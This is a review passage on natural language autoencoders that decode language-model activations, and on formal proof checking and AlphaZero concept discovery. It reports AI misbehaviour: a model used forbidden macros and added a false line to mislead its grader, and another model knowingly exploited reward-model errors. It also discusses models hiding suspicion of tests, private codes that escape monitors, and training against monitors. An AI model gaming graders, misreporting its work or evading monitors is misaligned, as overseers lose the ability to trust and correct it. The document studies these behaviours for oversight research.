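Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, objects that the descriptions partly reflect Opus 4.5's idea of how a thinking model sounds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their starting texts introduced unknown biases, but they also tested whether a description captured something the target model used. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about a man who sees a carrot and has to grab it. Before the model wrote the second line, the description of its activation at the end of the first mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, ran both versions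 through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its line in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit".

### Why a close match can come from a poor description

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that NLA descriptions can identify activations without explaining them, much as a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its contents. A description may contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does.

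*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early example from Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method. Chalnev's descriptions matched the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple classifiers applied directly to the activations classified them better than the decoder did. Chalnev took the 95.7% result mostly as a sign that the training cycle worked.

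A decoder could also score fairly well on reconstruction by quoting the end of the passage, without describing any reasoning. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each passage. It explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for one of their NLAs.

The verbaliser's descriptions could also carry hidden information in their wording. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. If the reconstructor depended on a code in the exact wording, these changes should have made its reconstructions much less accurate, but they reduced accuracy only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. The researchers found little evidence of a hidden code, though they think one would probably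 develop with enough training.

These tests can miss a code made of false claims, because a good paraphrase preserves the claim. In an invented example, a verbaliser might falsely write that a buyer wore a red hat whenever the buyer paid in silver, and the reconstructor would learn that the hat meant silver. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for such codes in artificial stories and marketplace scenes, where the true content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the two models developed private codes of this general kind. The false wording affected the original reconstructor in 53% to 89% of cases, but a separately trained reconstructor in only 8% to 23%. A developer could use the same comparison to look for codes in a real NLA.

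### False details

NLA descriptions also contain many plain errors. Given a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 decoder named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

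Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the usefulness and accuracy of descriptions from the four NLAs that Anthropic released for other companies' models. One judge saw only the description and answered questions about the source text, such as its topic or tense. Another compared each claim in the description with the source text.

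| Target model | Questions answered correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 76.4% |

The descriptions contained useful information even though most of their claims failed the check. In one case the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description correctly identified the subject as a person's real name but gave several conflicting false names. The error rates may overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's reasoning, because a claim about the model's plans could be true even if nothing in the source text supports it.

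Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, false claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and judges, but neither found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate.

One reason may be that the reconstruction depends on very few of the details. Dingeto replaced each specific claim in descriptions from a released Qwen NLA with a false alternative. Only about 2% of these changes detectably affected how well the reconstruction matched the original activation. The true share is probably higher, because in a control test, when a topic was present in the activation, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Still, training does little to make a verbaliser get a detail right if changing that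 detail doesn't affect the reward.

The verbaliser can also get no reward for true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, but the average of left and right is still zero, so the reconstructor can't make a better guess and the verbaliser gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation as well as the description. If the blurred copy could be either "right" or "up", the word "horizontal" shows that it is "right", and the verbaliser is rewarded. Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in false claims, but it can still reward unsupported wording.

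*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. A decoder reconstructs the source text from the activation, and a separate, fixed model answers questions about that reconstruction, which a person can also inspect. The method recovered up to 17.1 percentage points more of the general meaning than the strongest alternative, and up to 9.3 points more of the details. The reconstruction helps establish what the model that produced the activation read, but reveals less about what it intended to do.

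### Suspicions that Claude did not write down

Anthropic uses NLAs mainly to investigate models before release. One use is checking whether a model suspects it is being tested, since a suspicious model may behave better than it would in normal use. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded the activations at 50 random tokens of the response into text descriptions. They counted the transcript as showing suspicion if any description referred to a test.

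By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, it never expressed suspicion in writing. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives rates of 26% on a popular set of coding problems, 16% on a test of destructive coding, and under 1% in ordinary conversations that users had agreed to share.

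The method flags a transcript if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which could produce many false alarms. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, the method would flag about 40% of transcripts. To check for this, the researchers ran it on 50 transcripts of real coding work by Anthropic staff. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations.

Nobody can directly observe whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. The NLA measure rose when they strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested and fell when they weakened it. Rewriting the tests to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the differences could have been chance. These results support using the measure for comparisons, but they don't show that a reading of 20% means the model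 is suspicious in 20% of cases.

On a test that gave Claude an opportunity for blackmail, the measure missed suspicions that Claude had put in writing. The 50 sampled tokens often included none from the short passage containing those suspicions, and even the descriptions of tokens near that passage did not mention them. A description that shows no harmful intention is therefore weak evidence that the model has none.

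An NLA also provided evidence of cheating by Claude Mythos Preview. The instructions for one training task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions of the model's activations referred to a grader and presented the false line as a way to mislead it. A judge with access to those descriptions would have had evidence of intent that the model's written output did not contain.

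### Finding a planted fault

Anthropic also tested whether NLAs could help uncover the motive of a deliberately misaligned model. In an earlier project on hidden objectives, Anthropic had taught a model about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that include chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggested it was pursuing high scores in general rather than repeating 47 separate habits.

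Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5. An auditing agent questioned the model and had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting such errors. With an NLA but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time. Without an NLA, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations.

Dubach considers this comparison flattering to NLAs. When the agent could search the documents from which the model had learned about the errors, it did well by searching for terms such as "reward model", and the NLA gave no further benefit. Anthropic had emphasized the agent's success without the training data because, in practice, harmful data may be extremely rare or there may be no specific data to find. Dubach accepts that NLAs are most valuable when the auditor can't search the training data, but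 even then the agent failed in at least 85% of attempts.

The choice of layer also mattered. Text from an NLA trained just below the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while text from one trained two-thirds of the way up described individual habits such as the chocolate but not the motive behind them. Bazzani and Mossing later built an NLA that reads activations from 28 layers at once. It was better than the original at detecting concepts the researchers had inserted at an early layer, and about as good or better on their other tests.

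### Decoders that answer questions

Earlier decoders, called activation oracles, learned to answer questions about activations instead of writing open-ended descriptions. For example, researchers might instruct a model to discuss quantum mechanics in its next reply, record its activations, and remove the instruction. They then train a decoder to answer questions about what the model will do, using the original instruction to determine the correct answers.

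Activation oracles are convenient for a judge because it can ask them the same question about every attempt, such as whether the model knew that its program was wrong. An NLA might describe the programming language and never mention the error. But the wording of a question can influence an oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles from Opus 4.6 and found that rewording a question shifted the oracles' scores by up to 10 percentage points. When asked about a response concerning electronic locks, one oracle invented an explanation about making brand names memorable. The researchers give more weight to an NLA's unprompted description because the NLA isn't given a question around which it could build a plausible story.

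Both kinds of decoder can describe only what a language model can put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might act on a hidden trigger that it can't describe, even though other methods could detect the trigger in its activations. They don't know how serious this limitation is.

Bazzani and Mossing tested several kinds of information that a model may have but not report. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the essay itself, so the descriptions made some unreported knowledge easier to use. They were less helpful for explaining mistakes. In one test, a mark pointed to a wrong answer, and a judge used the description to decide whether the mark had caused the model's error. Neither training past the first 100 of 500 rounds nor the researchers' changes to the method improved the results.

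They suggest that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that NLAs and several similar methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changing the prompt would change the model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation for process feedback, which needs faithful accounts.

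### Rewarding the decoder

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded an NLA for making true claims. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the source text and several possible continuations, then scored the description from 1 to 9. The researchers added this score to the reconstruction reward, weighting it to account for about half of the variation in reward.

Penalising false claims throughout training reduced their number by making the decoder vaguer. For a passage about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes, the ordinary NLA wrongly mentioned UC Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised one described an "academic event or presentation", probably at a university. Applying the penalty only in a final 50 rounds of training improved accuracy with much less loss of detail, though the decoder became less sensitive to inserted concepts.

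The judge could check claims about the text, but its instructions gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's internal state. The training may therefore have made the decoder more accurate about what the target had read but not about why the target acted. During training on reconstruction, descriptions of the methods behind maths answers also became less useful after the first 100 rounds, even though the reconstruction kept improving.

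### Rewarding the model that the decoder reads

In these NLA experiments, rewards changed the decoder but not the target. Using descriptions as process feedback would mean training the target to produce activations with better descriptions. Dubach argues that this would remove what makes an NLA trustworthy, which is that training does not currently reward the target for having activations that decode in a particular way. Rewarding harmless descriptions could favour activations that the decoder describes as harmless but that still lead to cheating. Dubach does not test this experimentally, but something similar happened when OpenAI trained coding agents against a monitor of their chains of thought.

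False claims in the descriptions would also lead to wrong penalties. Suppose a developer reduces the reward whenever a description mentions a grader. In an invented set of 100 attempts, the target thinks about the grader in 10, and the descriptions mention it in 6 of those. They also mention a grader by mistake in 9 of the other 90. The developer would then penalise 15 attempts, including 9 in which the target had not thought about the grader, and would miss 4 of the 10 real cases.

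The decoder might also become outdated as the target changes. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that an NLA still worked on lightly retrained versions of its target, and that reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model. Longer training can cause more trouble. In Dingeto's small models, the accuracy of classifiers that had read facts from the activations fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. The activations still contained the facts in a different form, and a simple mathematical adjustment restored the classifiers' accuracy.

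Dingeto also tested two ways of training a target to be more readable. The first pushed the target's activations towards their own reconstructions, to make each activation agree with its description. At every strength tested, this removed facts that classifiers could previously read from the activations. The target's ability to predict text did not change, so a developer who measured only that would not have noticed the loss.

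The second method, RECAP, attaches small classifiers to the target during training and rewards the target for keeping chosen facts readable:

loss = text-prediction loss + *w* × classifier loss

Here *w* is the weight given to readability. The classifiers learn from correct answers, such as which words appeared in the text, instead of from the decoder's descriptions. In the artificial stories and scenes, new classifiers then identified the chosen facts perfectly, and newly trained NLAs reported them correctly almost every time. The private codes disappeared, and the target predicted text almost as well as before.

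The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text. New classifiers could read the chosen facts reliably, but a new NLA stated them correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with almost never for a model trained without RECAP. In one version of the training, with 512 rare words to detect, the attached classifiers achieved a low loss by nearly always answering that a word was absent. Only a separately trained classifier showed that the training had made nothing more readable. Giving present and absent words equal weight fixed this.

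RECAP requires a correct label for every fact it makes readable. A program can label whether a word appeared in a passage, but nobody can reliably label whether a model intended to mislead its grader. Dingeto's experiments also measured only how readable the facts were and didn't test whether the models behaved better.

The computation NLAs require is a further obstacle. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Anthropic considers this impractical for large-scale monitoring during training. It advises researchers to read descriptions for recurring themes and to confirm the findings by other methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) introduce a public website for trying the method and call for reliable, hard-to-game tests of NLAs.

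Developers can also use the descriptions to improve training without turning them into a reward. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one example, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, so researchers suspected faulty training data. They found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. A developer can correct such examples and then use the same NLA to check whether the problem is gone.

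## Formal proofs and chess concepts: reasoning that did not begin in human language

The researchers who decoded Claude's activations had only indirect evidence that their descriptions were right. Mathematics and chess offer firmer tests. A program can check a formal proof step by step, and a player who has learned something from a chess engine should find moves they would have missed before.

### What a proof checker certifies

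In Lean, a mathematical proof is a piece of code. Lean accepts the code only if every step follows by fixed rules from definitions, axioms and earlier results. A human grader may overlook a gap in a fluent argument, but Lean rejects any proof that has one. So when Lean accepts a model's proof, the theorem holds even if nobody can follow how the model found the proof.

But that theorem may not be the one people wanted. Someone has to translate the ordinary statement into Lean first, and language models increasingly do this too, which researchers call autoformalisation. *MechGeo* (2026) lists three ways a formal statement can satisfy Lean and still miss the intended theorem. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, can illustrate all three:

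| Fault | What the code states | Why it is easy to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory assumptions | Every number above 2 that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes | There are no such numbers |
| Trivial conclusion | Every even number above 2 is the sum of two whole numbers | Any number is itself plus zero |
| Different theorem | Some even number above 2 is the sum of two primes | 4 = 2 + 2 |

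Lean would correctly certify a proof of each statement, and none of them would settle the conjecture.

*SHADOWBENCH* (2026) describes a real case involving Brahmagupta's formula, which gives the area of a four-sided figure whose corners lie on a circle. Claude Code, working with a proof-writing agent, produced a theorem named after the formula and a valid proof of it. However, the theorem never defined the number *K* as the figure's area, but assumed an equation for *K* that already contained the usual division of the area into triangles, so the proof showed nothing about the area.

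### How often the translation is wrong

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) measured such mismatches on 227 mathematical statements. A statement compiles if Lean accepts it as well formed, even with the proof left blank. The paper's translation agent produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but only 131 (57.7%) kept the intended meaning, so about a third of the statements that compiled meant something else.

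The gap between the two rates was 29.5 percentage points for the agent and 1.3 to 21.2 points for seven systems that translated each statement in a single attempt. With Gemini 2.5 Pro controlling the agent, the gap fell to 11.0 points. According to the paper, repairing a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. In one example, the agent translated a claim about groups of matrices without requiring the matrices to be invertible. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix met every condition, although it lacks the identity matrix that the claim was about.

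Repairing a statement this way has a similar weakness to rewarding a readable account, although it isn't training. The agent revises the statement until it compiles, but the compiler doesn't check whether it has the intended meaning. Adding the compiler's result to the reward could make this problem worse. A developer can avoid part of it by choosing the formal statement in advance and rewarding the model only for proving it. If the model writes both the statement and the proof, it can earn the reward quickly by proving an easier theorem.

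These rates may not apply to research mathematics. *MathAtlas* (2026) points out that earlier tests of meaning focused on olympiad and undergraduate problems and did not measure whether definitions matched. An error in one definition can change every theorem that uses it.

Researchers can look for mismatches by comparing a translation with a reference written in Lean, but the reference may be wrong. *The Signal-Coverage Matrix* (2026) found a textbook exercise about part of the series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … whose reference version instead used a sum equal to *n*/(*n* + 2). Researchers can also have a model translate the Lean statement back into English. According to *FormalRx* (2026), this can hide errors, because the English may look consistent with the original even when the Lean statement is not. A judge who reads only the English could miss the mismatch because of this translation error.

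The instructions in *AIProver* (2026) tell a model to compare the two statements directly by finding the part of the code that expresses each clause of the English. The model must then look for anything in the code that isn't in the English, such as an extra assumption or a fixed value where the theorem should cover all values. This still relies on someone's judgement, but the judge only has to understand the theorem and its definitions, and can leave checking a proof of hundreds of pages to Lean.

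### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has released mathematics both with and without machine-checked proofs. In February 2026, it published prose attempts at ten research problems and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that, for another set of results, OpenAI helped write the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness.

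On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI said some of the others could contain errors and promised to correct them. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten families.

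A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some of them to repair proofs or correct statements. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit uncovered the problems, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

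Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs have errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that he is most concerned about the results without Lean proofs, which are the majority. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the failed attempts, outsiders could see how often the model writes convincing but incorrect proofs.

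Many of the manuscripts are hard to judge by reading. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, although Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that those he looked at cited other researchers better. In an article republished by Superinteressante as *“Matematicalipse”?*, a mathematician at Monash University wrote that a senior colleague had tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so incomprehensible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its response described at least one prominent result as a serious hallucination. The model may have misjudged an unfamiliar argument, so its response doesn't show that the result is wrong.

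The Lean proofs avoid this difficulty, but the released results don't allow a fair comparison of error rates. The formalised results may have been easier or received more attention, and mathematicians have not finished checking the rest.

### When the paper and the code differ

OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, came with a paper and Lean code. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge compared the paper with the code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that the code often imposes stronger conditions on the derivatives of functions than the corresponding results in the paper. One mismatch concerns an estimate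 in Lemma 8.6.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, but not the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The paper might still be correct, but Lean's verification of the code doesn't establish that. A judge who used the paper to assess the reasoning behind the verified proof would be assessing a different argument.

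Even if the code and the prose agree closely, the most important question may remain open. In October, OpenAI announced that its model had shown the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics that is part of another famous unsolved problem. A committee of five physicists examined the 1,147-page manuscript before releasing it. In his blog post *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Peter Woit says that in their assessments of the main result, the physicists mostly check that the Lean code agrees with the English claims.

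Woit disputes what the results mean. OpenAI described some of the additional material as a completion of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of known particles. Woit objects that the construction has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs. Lean can't settle this dispute, because it is about whether the mathematics describes the intended physical theory.

### Finding chess concepts in AlphaZero

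AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues asked whether some of the best human players could learn ideas from AlphaZero's activations. *PNAS* published the work in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

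AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and replies. The researchers assumed that when it clearly preferred one line of play to another, some concept explained the choice. They represented a concept as a list of numbers *v*, the same length as the activation at one layer, and looked for the solution to

minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every move compared

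Here *z*⁺ is the activation on the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the activation on the rejected one. The dot means multiplying corresponding numbers and adding the results. For example, if the activations were (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one, *v* = (1, 0, 0) would give scores of 3 and 1, which fits the preference. Keeping the total size of the numbers in *v* small makes most of them zero, which helps isolate one idea. The method also needs a way to exclude a list of all zeros, which would satisfy the formula without representing anything. For concepts that involve avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality.

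To find advanced concepts, researchers used positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero chose different moves. They then filtered the concepts in two ways.

The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as its teacher in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and was then tested on others. Students improved more on the concept when they trained on its positions than when they trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

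The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers recorded AlphaZero's activations for 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduced it more accurately than patterns from the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original concepts. A concept could pass this filter even if a human player had already thought of it, because the comparison covered only a sample of games.

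### What the grandmasters learned

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage:

1. They chose a move in each position, without help.
2. They studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations.
3. They chose moves in new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

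The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. They reported percentages without names, and the number of puzzles gives the counts in brackets:

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. In one puzzle from the first stage, AlphaZero's line was to move a bishop forward to provoke a pawn move, then retreat the bishop. The grandmaster moved the bishop straight to the retreat square, which looked natural but did not create the weakness in Black's pawns that would later make a queen sacrifice work. This player found none of the four moves for that concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

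The sample is very small, and grandmaster 4 gained only one correct answer. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16. The later puzzles may also have been easier. The researchers compared concept positions with random ones when they taught networks, but not when they taught people, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. They also did not test whether the players won more games. However, some players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

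The players didn't learn every concept. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about valuing space over material, but not in a later puzzle on the same concept. Even the correct answer didn't prove complete understanding, because the player's comments on the first puzzle showed that they had understood the general plan but overlooked an important queen move.

### Testing a translation by what its reader can do

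The grandmasters learned from example positions and calculations, not from written explanations of each concept. Schut and colleagues say the concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. Their rough description of one, manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, would give a grandmaster little help in choosing a move. The players praised some of the ideas as clever, but this did not count towards their scores.

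Scoring an explanation by how well the reader then solves new puzzles avoids rewarding explanations that are persuasive but useless. A reader could still improve for the wrong reason, a risk raised in the belief-matching work on neuralese. For example, a player might learn to look for quieter moves without grasping the concept. Varied test positions, including some where the concept doesn't apply, would help reveal this.

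The test also leaves open whether the concept caused AlphaZero's choice. On puzzles with known strategic themes, the researchers added the list of numbers representing the theme to AlphaZero's activations and found that its play could improve. This shows that the network can use such lists, but the themes came from human chess rather than the newly discovered concepts. Nobody trained AlphaZero to produce concepts that were easier to teach, so the study can't show whether such training would have changed how it chose its moves.

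A developer could have a student network read a decoder's explanations and reward the decoder according to how much they improve the student's answers. But this would be a form of outcome feedback, because someone has to know which answers are right. In chess, AlphaZero's moves were treated as the right answers. The right answers to long-term policy forecasts aren't known yet, so the developer would have to test the explanations on shorter forecasts and hope that the improvement carried over.
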